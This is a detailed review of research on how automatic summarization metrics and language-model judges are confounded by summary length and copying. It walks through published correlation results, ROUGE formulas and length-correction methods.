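Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found a similar drop in agreement with human ratings. In the recent papers they surveyed, new systems beat earlier ones on CNN/DailyMail by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, so they calculated tau using only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other. They used *SummEval* and REALSumm, another set of rated CNN/DailyMail summaries, which covers 25 systems.

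| | All pairs | Pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points |
|---|---|---|
| *SummEval* | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 orders 54 per cent of the pairs correctly. BERTScore's correlation also fell, from 0.77 over all *SummEval* pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that ROUGE gets most of its positive correlation from easy pairs, where systems differ by 5 or 10 points. They caution that few close pairs exist. A fifth of the *SummEval* pairs is only 24, and the human rankings are unstable when the articles change.

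A small but consistent effect of length or copying can reverse the order of two nearly equal systems, so confounds also matter most for close pairs. But agreement also fell in the studies by Bhandari and colleagues and by Deutsch and colleagues, which did not select systems by how much they copy, so the drop that Durmus and colleagues found is not specific evidence about copying.

A narrow range alone should push accuracy towards 50 per cent, not below it, but chance is enough to explain the figures near 40 per cent. If a metric ordered nine systems at random, its pairwise accuracy would average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 13 points. Density, FactCC and DAE are all within one standard deviation of that average, and the limit on density may have left fewer than nine systems, which would make the standard deviation larger. A more informative test would choose systems with similar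 density and widely different faithfulness. A metric that detects faithfulness should rank those systems well, whereas one that depends on copying should fail.

### A metric trained to ignore density

Durmus and colleagues also built a metric that should depend less on density. It uses Electra, a pretrained language model, to turn an article and its summary into a list of numbers. One predictor uses these numbers to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful, and a second uses them to estimate the summary's density.

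Training normally adjusts a whole model to reduce its errors. Here the density predictor adjusts itself in the usual way, but the researchers reverse its signal when it reaches Electra. Electra therefore learns a representation that helps the first predictor and hinders the second. In effect, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{density}}$$

where each *L* is a predictor's error and λ sets the weight of the reversed signal. The researchers raise λ gradually from 0 to 1. The training examples are the synthetic ones made for FactCC, so the researchers could also train the same Electra model on the same data without the density predictor. This is the fairest comparison:

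| Metric | All pairs | Abstractive and faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Electra without density predictor | 77.85% | 27.70% |
| Electra with density predictor | 85.27% | 59.20% |

The new metric's correlation with density on single summaries is 0.28, compared with 0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE. Faithful summaries in this dataset tend to copy more, so even a perfect faithfulness metric would correlate somewhat with density.

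The accuracy of 59.20 per cent is within one standard deviation of what ordering nine systems at random would produce, although it is the best result in the subgroup and Durmus and colleagues report it as significantly better than the earlier metrics. Of the 31.5-point gain over the plain Electra model, 22.3 points only bring accuracy from below chance up to chance.

The result for all pairs is stronger evidence. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points, or about nine of the 120 pairs, even though the training had made a useful predictor harder to use. The plain model had apparently relied on copying where better evidence was available. The researchers do not report how well the new metric correlates with ratings of single summaries, so it is unclear whether the metric would also be better at choosing among several outputs for one article.

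### Which metrics follow length

Fabbri and colleagues tested whether summary length correlated with the metrics in their collection. At the system level, most metrics correlated only weakly with length. The exceptions were S3, BLANC and SUPERT, which they suggest may favour longer summaries. S3 combines the scores of other metrics using weights learned from human judgments. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in missing words in the source. SUPERT compares the summary with a substitute reference made of important source sentences. Adding more source content to a summary could therefore raise its BLANC or SUPERT score.

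Their correlations with human ratings resemble those of length. The figures below are Kendall's tau for the 16 systems, and S3 appears in one of its two versions:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| S3 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| SUPERT | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

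S3 performs much like a word count here. For relevance, it does no better than length. With only 16 systems, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, since an unrelated ranking would produce a tau with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

Length probably predicts consistency in this collection because the extractive systems copy whole sentences and some of them write long summaries, such as RNES with its 100 words. The relationship is otherwise surprising, since adding words gives a system more chances to make a mistake. Length is therefore partly a sign of copying. Both are also correlated with quality, so a metric that responds to either one will appear to measure faithfulness.

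BERTScore recall has a tau of 0.66 with consistency, while its precision has a tau of −0.19 and its F1 has a tau of 0.04. All three are computed from the same outputs and references, but extra words tend to raise recall and lower precision. Length is therefore a likely reason for at least part of the gap, although Fabbri and colleagues do not test this.

Of all the measures they tried, density has the third-highest tau with consistency, behind ROUGE-3 (0.71) and BERTScore recall. They suggest that metrics based on long shared word sequences do well on consistency because most neural systems of the period were not very abstractive. If so, these metrics should become less useful as systems reword more.

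Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, applied the check to a reference-free metric of their own, which they designed to measure relevance. It gives each n-gram in the source a weight that is high if the n-gram is frequent in that document and rare in others. The score is the total weight of the n-grams that the summary shares with the source, divided by the total for the source. Adding source phrases to a summary therefore raises its score, and the full document would score highest. To prevent this, the researchers multiply the score by a length penalty:

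$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(20\,\frac{|S|}{|A|}-10\right)}$$

As before, |*S*| and |*A*| are the lengths of the summary and the source. For a 100-word summary of a CNN/DailyMail article of average length, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.999. The multiplier falls to 0.5 only when the summary is half as long as the article. The penalty stops a system from scoring well by returning the whole article, but it barely changes the scores of summaries of ordinary length.

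The correlations for single summaries are as expected for such a metric. The first column gives the metric's Pearson correlation with human ratings of relevance. For RoSE, another set of CNN/DailyMail summaries, it gives the correlation with overall human ratings made without a reference. The arXiv and GovReport sets contain summaries of long scientific papers and government reports.

| Dataset | Human rating | Length | Coverage | Density |
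|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SummEval* | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| RoSE | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| arXiv | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| GovReport | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.03 |

On both news datasets, the metric correlates more strongly with summary length than with human ratings. On arXiv, it correlates slightly more strongly with human ratings. On GovReport, it tends to score summaries higher when they are long relative to their source (its correlation with compression is −0.54). Raw word counts don't show this pattern because the source documents differ so much in length.

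At the system level, the same metric correlates with human ratings of relevance at 0.67 on *SummEval*, 0.78 on arXiv and 0.71 on GovReport. Those figures alone give little reason to suspect a problem. Gigant and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the comparison with length, because developers of new metrics rarely have an incentive to make it.

The ratings may also depend on length. Gigant and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who built RoSE and observed that people rating summaries without a reference tend to favour longer ones. Where raters have this bias, a metric can correlate better with their ratings by also favouring longer summaries.

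### Language-model judges

FactCC, DAE and the systems in *SummEval* date from 2021 or earlier, and researchers now often use general-purpose language models as judges. These judges can agree well with people. In Gigant and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a system-level correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of relevance on *SummEval*, the highest of any single metric they tried. However, they compared only their own metric, not Gemini's scores, with length and copying.

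*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) contains the nearest equivalent of the density test for a judge. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human labels of faithfulness from surface features such as word overlap, then applied it to new summaries, many of them written by large language models. They classed a summary as easy if the classifier labeled it correctly with high confidence, hard if the classifier was wrong and fairly confident, and medium otherwise.

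All six metrics tested separated faithful from unfaithful summaries best in the easy group. Two older metrics, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, did much worse on medium and hard cases. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge and prompted for a faithfulness score, declined less on medium cases but also did poorly on hard ones. This suggests that its scores also correlate with surface features, though less than those of the older metrics.

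Part of the decline follows from how the researchers formed the groups. A summary counts as hard only if its human label contradicts a confident prediction from surface features. Summaries that raters mislabeled are more likely to end up in this group, where a metric that scores them correctly will appear wrong, so even a perfect metric would do worse on hard cases. The differences between metrics are more informative than the decline, because all the metrics were compared with the same labels.

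*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open-weight judges of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters on *SummEval*. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness, the dimension being rated and the steps of the rating scale, then measured how far the actual scores were from the predictions. Estimates of overall quality from the judges with at least 7 billion parameters had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those from the human experts. But the two groups' scores deviated from the predictions on different summaries, with a correlation of only 0.09 between the deviations.

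Copying seems to be involved in this difference. Cong and colleagues call a case hard if its deviation is above the median for that group of raters. For summaries from extractive systems, 51.8 per cent of cases were hard for the judges and 38.9 per cent were hard for people. For abstractive systems, the figures were 49.4 and 53.7 per cent. The measure ignores the direction of a deviation, so this pattern could arise if a judge gave copied text full marks for consistency regardless of its other qualities, or if it marked copied text too low. Cong and colleagues could also partly predict which cases were easy for people and hard for judges, but their predictors combined length and compression with vocabulary and other features.

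*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limited variation in length by comparing human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words, taken from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, with summaries that language models were asked to write in about 100 words. Nine judge models with up to about 12 billion parameters compared each pair in both orders and rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest judge, the preference for generated summaries was strongest when they shared few words with the human summary. A preference for longer text is unlikely to explain this result, because the language models were asked for summaries about as long as the human ones.

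Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings of these pairs, so their results don't show whether the preference is a bias. The experts in *SummEval* rated CNN/DailyMail's references lower than the first three sentences of the article, so the judges may have been right to reject many of them. The effect of overlap is also not very surprising, because as two summaries become more alike, there is less to choose between them, and their order in the prompt increasingly decides the answer.

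*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that, in human evaluation, human-written summaries had win rates of 0.70 to 0.95 against those of five language models, and that model judges supported this result. It describes the models' summaries as polished but less informative. The contrast with Fang and colleagues' results suggests that judges do not always favour generated text, although the two studies used different judges and datasets.

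A judge's errors can also vary with length even if it doesn't favour long texts. *SummEval*'s summaries are too short to show much of this. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) grouped longer texts of several kinds by length and measured how often judges were right. Accuracy generally declined with length on three of its six datasets, but on another, some judges were more accurate on the longer texts. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) studied short hotel descriptions and found that some judges marked too many faithfulness errors and others too few. A judge that did either equally for every system would distort the scores but not the ranking.

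No published test seems to compare a leading 2026 model's summary scores with length, density and human ratings. Cong and colleagues and Fang and colleagues used small models, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Such a test would be inexpensive because *SummEval*'s summaries and ratings are public, but that also means a recent model may have seen them in training, so the results would need some caution.

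### Why these comparisons cannot establish cause

One possible explanation for DAE's correlation of 0.76 with density is that DAE gives copied text a high score because it is copied. In that case, replacing an accurate paraphrase with the original sentence would raise the score without making the summary more faithful.

Alternatively, DAE may detect garbled sentences. Some of the neural systems in *SummEval* repeated words or joined fragments of different sentences, which breaks up copied runs and lowers density. A metric that reacted only to garbling would therefore correlate with density, and it would lose much of its correlation with the ratings when density was held fixed. It would also do badly among the abstractive and faithful systems, because that subgroup leaves out the systems with the most errors. Durmus and colleagues found all three results. If this explanation is right, however,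 lengthening the copied passages in a well-written summary would not change its DAE score.

Their adversarial metric offers some evidence against the second explanation. Training that removes information about density should also remove signs of garbling that correlate with it, yet the ranking of all 16 systems improved. But this experiment changes the metric, not the summaries, so it cannot show how FactCC or DAE scores would change if a summary copied more.

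Length raises the same difficulty. S3 scores may rise because of the extra words themselves, or because of the content that systems with longer summaries happened to select. Partial correlation cannot separate these explanations, because it removes any real benefit of the extra words along with the spurious one and leaves in the effects of unmeasured variables. *SummEval* also has only one output per system for each article, so it cannot provide a within-input correlation. Only an experiment that changes the length of a single summary, or how much it copies, can show what affects a metric's score.

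## Experiments that change the length of summaries

If a metric responds to length itself, changing a summary's length and little else should change its score. For ROUGE, the formula partly determines how the score changes. Nallapati and colleagues recommended F1 because it can penalize excess words, but the penalty is weak, and extra words often raise the score at the lengths neural systems usually write.

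### When an extra sentence raises F1

With *M* matching words, a summary of |*S*| words and a reference of |*R*| words, the ROUGE-1 formulas for precision and recall combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{|S|+|R|}$$

Suppose someone adds a sentence of *k* words, *m* of which match reference words that the summary had not matched before. F1 rises if

$$\frac{2(M+m)}{|S|+k+|R|} > \frac{2M}{|S|+|R|}$$

Multiplying out and cancelling the common terms leaves

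$$\frac{m}{k} > \frac{M}{|S|+|R|} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

An added sentence therefore raises F1 whenever its share of matching words exceeds half the current F1. For example, if a 50-word summary has 20 matches with a 56-word reference, F1 is 40/106, or 0.377, and the threshold is 19 per cent. Adding 12 words, of which 3 match (25 per cent), raises F1 to 46/118, or 0.390, even though precision falls from 0.40 to 0.37.

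The threshold is lower than the summary's precision, because *M*/(|*S*| + |*R*|) is smaller than *M*/|*S*|. An added sentence can therefore raise the score even if it matches the reference much less well than the rest of the summary does. The threshold is lowest for the lowest-scoring summaries. At an F1 of 0.20, one new match in every nine words is enough, and common words such as "the" and "of" can supply many of these matches. Repeating a word stops helping once the summary contains it as often as the reference does, because further copies add length but no matches.

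ROUGE-2 follows the same rule with word pairs. Its scores on news summaries are usually below 0.2, so adding a sentence can raise F1 even if fewer than a tenth of its word pairs match the reference.

### The same system at different lengths

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of length by varying the length of four systems' summaries of the CNN/DailyMail test articles. The first system returned the article's opening sentences, the second returned randomly chosen sentences, and the third was TextRank. These three produced summaries of 50 to 300 words. The fourth was Pointer-Generator, a neural system that can copy words or generate them. The researchers controlled the length of its summaries by setting a minimum and maximum, up to about 150 words.

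As summaries got longer, recall rose and precision fell in every case. F1 for both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 rose steeply at first and then declined slowly. No system scored better above 100 words than it did with shorter summaries. Below 100 words, where most neural summaries fall, the curves of different systems cross, so which system scores highest can depend on the length of each system's summaries.

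This shape follows from the formula. A short summary has a low F1 and many reference words still to match, so adding almost any sentence from the article raises F1. As the summary grows, the threshold rises and fewer reference words are left to match, until adding another sentence no longer raises F1.

The random system shows how low the threshold is in practice. Its average F1 is 0.245 at 43 words, 0.280 at 62 and 0.296 at 85. With a 56-word reference, those scores correspond to roughly 12, 16.5 and 21 matches. About 23 per cent of the first 19 extra words therefore match, and about 19 per cent of the next 23, while the threshold, half the F1, is never more than 15 per cent. These are averages over many articles, and a random sentence would add less to a good summary, which already matches many of the common words. But adding one would come close to raising the F1 even in the example above,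 where the threshold is 19 per cent.

Sun and colleagues found that the pattern persisted when they compared embeddings. They used five different methods to turn each opening-sentence summary and each reference into a single embedding, then measured how similar the two were. With all five methods, similarity rose with summary length up to 100 words and then levelled off or fell slightly.

The longer summaries may still have been better, since opening sentences carry news and a 90-word opening covers more of it than a 50-word one. The random system is better evidence that length affects scores, because it has no skill at choosing content, yet it gains 5 points (on the usual 0–100 scale) between 43 and 85 words.

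### Dividing by the score of random sentences

Sun and colleagues also used the random system to correct for length. They divided each system's F1 by the mean F1, over ten runs, of randomly selected sentences with the same average length. A result of 1.40 means that the system scores 40 per cent above random selection. They did not divide by length itself because F1 does not change linearly with length. They also rejected a penalty for departing from the reference length, since this would assume that the reference length is ideal.

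They applied the method to 16 systems whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words. The table shows seven of them. Its last column subtracts the random score, whereas their method divides by it. Latent is an extractive system, and its compressed version shortens the extracted sentences. Lead-3 returns the first three sentences. Pointer-cov is Pointer-Generator with an added mechanism against repetition.

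| System | Words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random F1 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 | 0.117 |
| TextRank, limit of 50 | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 | 0.086 |
| Bottom-Up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 | 0.140 |
| Pointer-cov | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 | 0.112 |
| TextRank, limit of 70 | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 | 0.075 |
| Latent | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 | 0.113 |
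| Lead-3 | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 | 0.105 |

Many papers on neural summarizers at the time reported that their systems scored below lead-3. When F1 is divided to correct for length, lead-3 falls from 4th place to 11th, well behind pointer-cov, and the compressed version of Latent rises from 14th to 3rd. Compressing the extracted sentences makes the summaries worse by plain F1 but better by the ratio. TextRank also does better with the lower word limit. Bottom-Up stays near the top on both measures, so its high score doesn't come from length.

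Sun and colleagues report that the correlation between score and length falls from 0.500 to 0.205. The 0.205 seems to be missing a minus sign, because the lengths and ratios they list for the 16 systems give about −0.2. A variant in their appendix, which cuts the last random sentence to match the length exactly, gives −0.115. With 16 systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero, but the negative sign fits their caveat that short summaries can beat a random baseline by a large ratio more easily than long ones can. If every word of a 43-word summary matched a 56-word reference, its F1 would be 0.87, or 3.5 times the random score for that length. An 85-word summary that contained the whole reference would reach 0.79, or 2.7 times the random score for its length.

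Dividing by the baseline may therefore favour short summaries a little. Subtracting the baseline instead is a simple check, since it doesn't multiply the advantage of having a weak baseline. Across the 16 systems, the differences have almost no correlation with length, and the main changes in ranking remain. Compressed Latent is still third, and lead-3 is still narrowly behind pointer-cov.

The re-ranking shows that several published conclusions depended on length. Without a comparison with human ratings, it does not show that the new order is closer to what readers would choose.

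### Human ratings of longer summaries

In the same paper, Sun and colleagues ran a human pilot to test whether people's ratings also follow length. Crowd workers rated six systems' summaries of 60 *Newsroom* articles on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions covered how well the summary captured the article's key points (informativeness), relevance, efficiency, unnecessary content, how much a reader would still learn from the article, and whether the summary could replace it. The systems' average summary lengths ranged from 31 to 79 words.

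Average length correlated with informativeness at 0.96. Its correlations with the other qualities were weaker, and with only six systems, none of those was statistically significant. Informativeness ranged only from 2.96 to 3.36, and the systems differed in much more than length.

The follow-up experiment changed length directly. Workers saw the reference and the opening sentences of the article, cut at four different length limits, and rated informativeness and verbosity. A higher verbosity rating means a less wordy summary.

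| Average length (words) | Informativeness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 38.0 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 53.4 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 75.1 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 92.5 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

Adding ten words from the same article raised informativeness ratings by 0.2 points on average. This need not be a bias, because the longer openings contain more information and the question asked about information. But the verbosity ratings barely changed, so averaging the two ratings would still favour the longest version. Sun and colleagues recommend adding questions that measure how precisely a summary selects content.

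They also tried to correct the system ratings by dividing them by the informativeness of opening sentences of the same length. This replaced one length effect with its opposite. The shortest system moved from last place to first, and the corrected ratings correlate with length at about −0.98. A likely reason is that the two rating tasks were not comparable. Lead-3 summaries of 79 words got 3.36 for informativeness in the first task, while openings of 75 words got 4.94 in the second, where workers had the reference in front of them. Ratios of ratings on a scale that starts at 1 also have no clear meaning.

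### Comparing systems at several fixed lengths

An older solution is to compare summaries at each of several fixed lengths. The first DUC tests did this with human references written for each length, but later tests used a single length because of the cost. *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2018) examined whether references of one length could be used to evaluate summaries of every length.

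The DUC 2001 data show why it is useful to evaluate systems at several summary lengths. In that data, 14 systems summarized groups of articles in 50, 100, 200 and 400 words. The human rankings of the systems at 50 and 400 words correlated at only 0.61, and the best system at 50 words came sixth at both 200 and 400. Evidently, a system can be good at picking the main point but poor at choosing what else to include in a longer summary.

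When summaries were scored against three references of matching length, ROUGE-1 recall correlated with human scores at 0.86, averaged over the four lengths. Scoring summaries of all four lengths against the 50-word references gave 0.87, and scoring them against the 400-word references gave 0.82. Results for ROUGE-L were similar. For ROUGE-2, the correlation was lower with the 50-word references than with matching ones, by 0.01 on the 2001 data and 0.05 on the 2002 data. Shapira and colleagues conclude that short references are enough, at least on these two collections, which were the only ones they knew of with everything the test required.

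Each of these correlations was calculated only among systems writing at the same length, so the result does not justify comparing one system's 50-word summaries with another's 85-word summaries. It does remove the main practical objection to testing at several lengths, because evaluators can reuse existing references instead of writing new ones. It also lets developers plot recall against length to see what a system gains from additional words. One DUC system scored lower with 400 words than other systems did with 200.

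### Scoring summaries against the wrong reference

Making a summary longer usually adds content, so a higher score could come from either the extra length or the extra content. In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) removed differences in quality from the comparison. They tested 14 metrics on summaries that three neural models (BART, Longformer and T5) produced from CNN/DailyMail, the how-to site WikiHow and Reddit posts.

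They first sorted the summaries into 100 groups, using ten ranges of article length and ten of reference length. Within each group, they compared the scores of shorter and longer summaries, then averaged the results over the groups. This keeps differences in article or reference length from being mistaken for an effect of summary length. But the articles in a group still differ in other ways, and a model may write more when an article is easier to summarize.

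They then shuffled the summaries, so that a metric scored each one against the reference for a different article. These mismatched summaries are bad at any length, so if longer ones still score higher, quality cannot be the reason.

To measure the effect, Guo and Vosoughi fitted a Bayesian network, which models how the probability of each score depends on the lengths of the article, the reference and the summary. They used it to calculate how much the expected score changes when a summary's length rises by ten percentiles, for example from the fourth tenth of summaries to the fifth. The table gives this change in points on a 0–100 scale, averaged over the three models. ChrF compares runs of characters, while ROUGE compares runs of words.

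| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, own reference | CNN/DailyMail, shuffled | WikiHow, own reference | WikiHow, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| chrF | 1.33 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| BLANC | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | −0.42 | 0.26 | −1.05 |

For ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, the gain in the shuffled data, where summaries are about the wrong story, is almost two thirds of the gain in the original data. Over the nine steps from the shortest tenth of summaries to the longest, the shuffled summaries gain about 4 points. That is close to the 5 points that random sentences gained in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and much more than the half point by which new systems typically beat earlier ones in the papers that Deutsch and colleagues surveyed.

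Subtracting one column from the other does not isolate quality. Unrelated news stories share few word pairs, so ROUGE-2 finds almost no matches in the shuffled data, however long the summary is. Its 0.03 reflects this floor and does not mean that length has no effect on ROUGE-2 when the summary is about the right story. A shuffled summary also starts from a lower F1, so an extra sentence needs a smaller share of matches to raise the score. BLANC has a similar floor, since a summary of the wrong article gives little help in filling in the missing words of the source.

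Unlike the other metrics, BERTScore did not consistently favour longer summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, longer summaries scored slightly higher when compared with their own references but lower when compared with the wrong ones. On the Reddit data, scores fell by about 1.1 points per step in length with either reference. Guo and Vosoughi suggest that longer texts dilute the meaning the metric depends on, but they do not test this. A correction that assumes every metric favours long summaries would make BERTScore worse on some data.

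### Adjusting scores to the reference length

Guo and Vosoughi also used the network to correct scores. They added the identity of the system as another variable and obtained two predictions for each summary: ŝ*ᵍ*, the expected score at its actual length, and ŝ*ʳ*, the expected score if it were as long as its reference. The adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - \alpha\,s\,\frac{\hat s_g-\hat s_r}{\hat s_g}$$

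where *s* is the original score and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1 this reduces to *s* × ŝ*ʳ*/ŝ*ᵍ*, which simply rescales the score to the reference length. The text of the paper divides by ŝ*ʳ* where the equation has ŝ*ᵍ*. The equation is probably what they intended, because the other version does not reduce to a rescaling. In practice the discrepancy is small. If the original score and ŝ*ᵍ* are both 0.40 and ŝ*ʳ* is 0.36, full correction gives 0.360 by the equation and 0.356 by the text.

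They tested the correction on 14 systems from *SummEval*, comparing each metric's ranking with the experts' ranking for coherence. They tried nine strengths from 1/16 to 16, and also tried linear regression in place of the network and the random-sentence ratio of Sun and colleagues. These are the values of Kendall's tau at the best strength for each method:

| Metric | Unadjusted | Bayesian network | Linear regression | Random-sentence ratio |
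|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| chrF | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 14 metrics | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

METEOR, like ROUGE, compares words with a reference, but it also matches different forms of a word. METEOR and chrF together account for about 40 per cent of the network's total gain across the 14 metrics. ROUGE-1, the most widely used of these metrics, gets worse with the network but improves with plain regression. The random-sentence ratio brings almost no improvement on average. This result is the closest thing to the human check that the original re-ranking lacked.

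The average gain of 0.10 in tau means that only about five more of the 91 pairs formed by the fourteen systems are in the right order. The researchers also chose the strength that worked best on the same systems and articles they used to report the gain, and they did not confirm it on a separate set. For the network, removing a quarter of the predicted effect of length worked best, and better than removing all of it.

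Coherence is an odd choice for testing a length adjustment. Guo and Vosoughi treat it as an overall measure of quality, but *SummEval*'s experts rated relevance and consistency separately. Coherence has almost no correlation with length in *SummEval*, so removing length from a metric should help it predict coherence. The same adjustment could easily lower a metric's agreement with consistency ratings, because systems with longer summaries tended to get higher ones. A convincing test would report results for all four qualities and choose α on other data.

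The adjustment also assumes that the reference length is the right one, which Sun and colleagues had called a fairly strong assumption. For CNN/DailyMail, this means that an ideal summary is as long as a few bullet points on a news site.

### Metrics that penalize longer translations

In machine translation, by contrast, the best reference-free metrics often penalize length. Many of them estimate a total penalty for the errors in a translation. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated adding correct content from using more words for the same content, two changes that experiments on summaries tend to mix.

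The first experiment used human translations from English into ten languages, revised by professional editors and assumed to be free of errors. Six metrics scored the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. Each step adds only correct text, so the score should not fall, but it fell for all six metrics in all ten languages.

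For the second test, a language model rewrote translations several times, and the researchers selected pairs of rewrites that differed in length but had similar automatic quality scores. Two professional annotators then compared each pair without being told which version was shorter. The researchers kept only the 1,759 pairs that both annotators judged equal in quality. A metric unaffected by length should score the shorter version higher half the time.

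| Metric | Change from one to five segments (points out of 100) | Shorter version preferred, from English | Shorter version preferred, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | −4.0 to −8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | −1.5 to −5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | −2.5 to −9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | −5.4 to −13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 as judge | −1.8 to −8.6 | 40.6% | 42.2% |

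The first two metrics are models trained on human error ratings, and the others are language models instructed to list errors. The Gemini row combines two models, with Pro scoring the growing passages and Flash the rewrites. Flash scored the longer wording higher in about 58 per cent of cases, counting ties as half, which is far beyond chance with this many pairs. Pro gave passages lower scores as they grew. The direction of the length effect therefore depends on what the additional words do.

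Longer passages score lower partly because the metric adds up errors without dividing by length. Each minor error lowers the score by 4 points. If the metric assigns a small probability of error to every sentence, the expected penalty grows with each sentence. Zhang and colleagues argue that the observed drops are too large to reflect real imperfections. This is plausible for the 13.5-point drop, which equals more than three minor errors in text that professionals had revised, but less certain for the smallest drops.

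The researchers traced the effect in MetricX-24 to its training data, where long translations with no errors were rare, so the model learned to predict errors in long passages, including those with none. Larger versions trained on the same data were no less affected by length in the test with rewrites. They then retrained MetricX to predict errors per unit of length and multiplied its predictions by the length. With this change, the scores of passages longer than three segments fell less, and agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original model's.

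The same problem could arise for any faithfulness metric that counts unsupported statements in a summary without dividing by the total number of statements. Such a metric would tend to favour short summaries, whereas ROUGE tends to favour long ones.

### Padding and rewriting summaries for language-model judges

In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on human-written summaries of 50 documents from each of four scientific collections. They altered the summaries in several ways. In one test, they appended up to five sentences from other documents. In two others, the language model Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the summaries, making them longer without adding information in one and shorter while preserving the content in the other. The judges were two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Prometheus-7B, a smaller model trained for evaluation.

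The figures are rank correlations between the amount of alteration and the average score. A metric that measures content should have a negative correlation for unrelated sentences and a correlation near zero for the rewrites.

| Score | Unrelated sentences added | Rewritten longer | Rewritten shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Llama, relevance | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
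| Llama, informativeness | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, overall | −0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prometheus, relevance | −0.56 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Prometheus, informativeness | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prometheus, overall | −0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first column is the clearest evidence that padding can raise a judge's score. Both judges tended to rate a summary as more informative after it gained sentences about some other paper. None of the added information concerns the document, so these ratings are defensible only in the literal sense that the text contains more information. Llama's overall score barely changed with padding, while ROUGE-1 fell at every step. Random sentences raised ROUGE in Sun and colleagues' experiment because they came from the article being summarized. Here they come from a different paper and are added to a summary that already matches its reference, so the threshold for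 a gain is as high as it can be.

Both judges' informativeness and overall scores rose when the summary got longer and also when it got shorter. Cachola and colleagues read the other two columns as strong sensitivity to length in most of the judges' scores, but this pattern suggests an effect of the rewriting, which was common to both tests. Llama rewrote summaries written by humans, and Fang and colleagues found that judge models usually choose a generated summary over a human one even at matched lengths. The only judge-based score in the study that rose with lengthening and fell with shortening was Prometheus's estimate of how much of the information a particular reader needs is in the summary.

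The correlations of exactly 1.00 are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the rewriting tests seem to have compared the original with only one altered version. A rank correlation over two points can only be 1, −1 or undefined (which some programs record as 0), so it shows the direction of a change but not its size. The study's second measure, whether a score stayed within 5 per cent of its starting value, gives slight evidence of a real length effect. Llama's overall and coherence scores changed by more than 5 per cent when the summary was lengthened and by less than 5 per cent when it was shortened.

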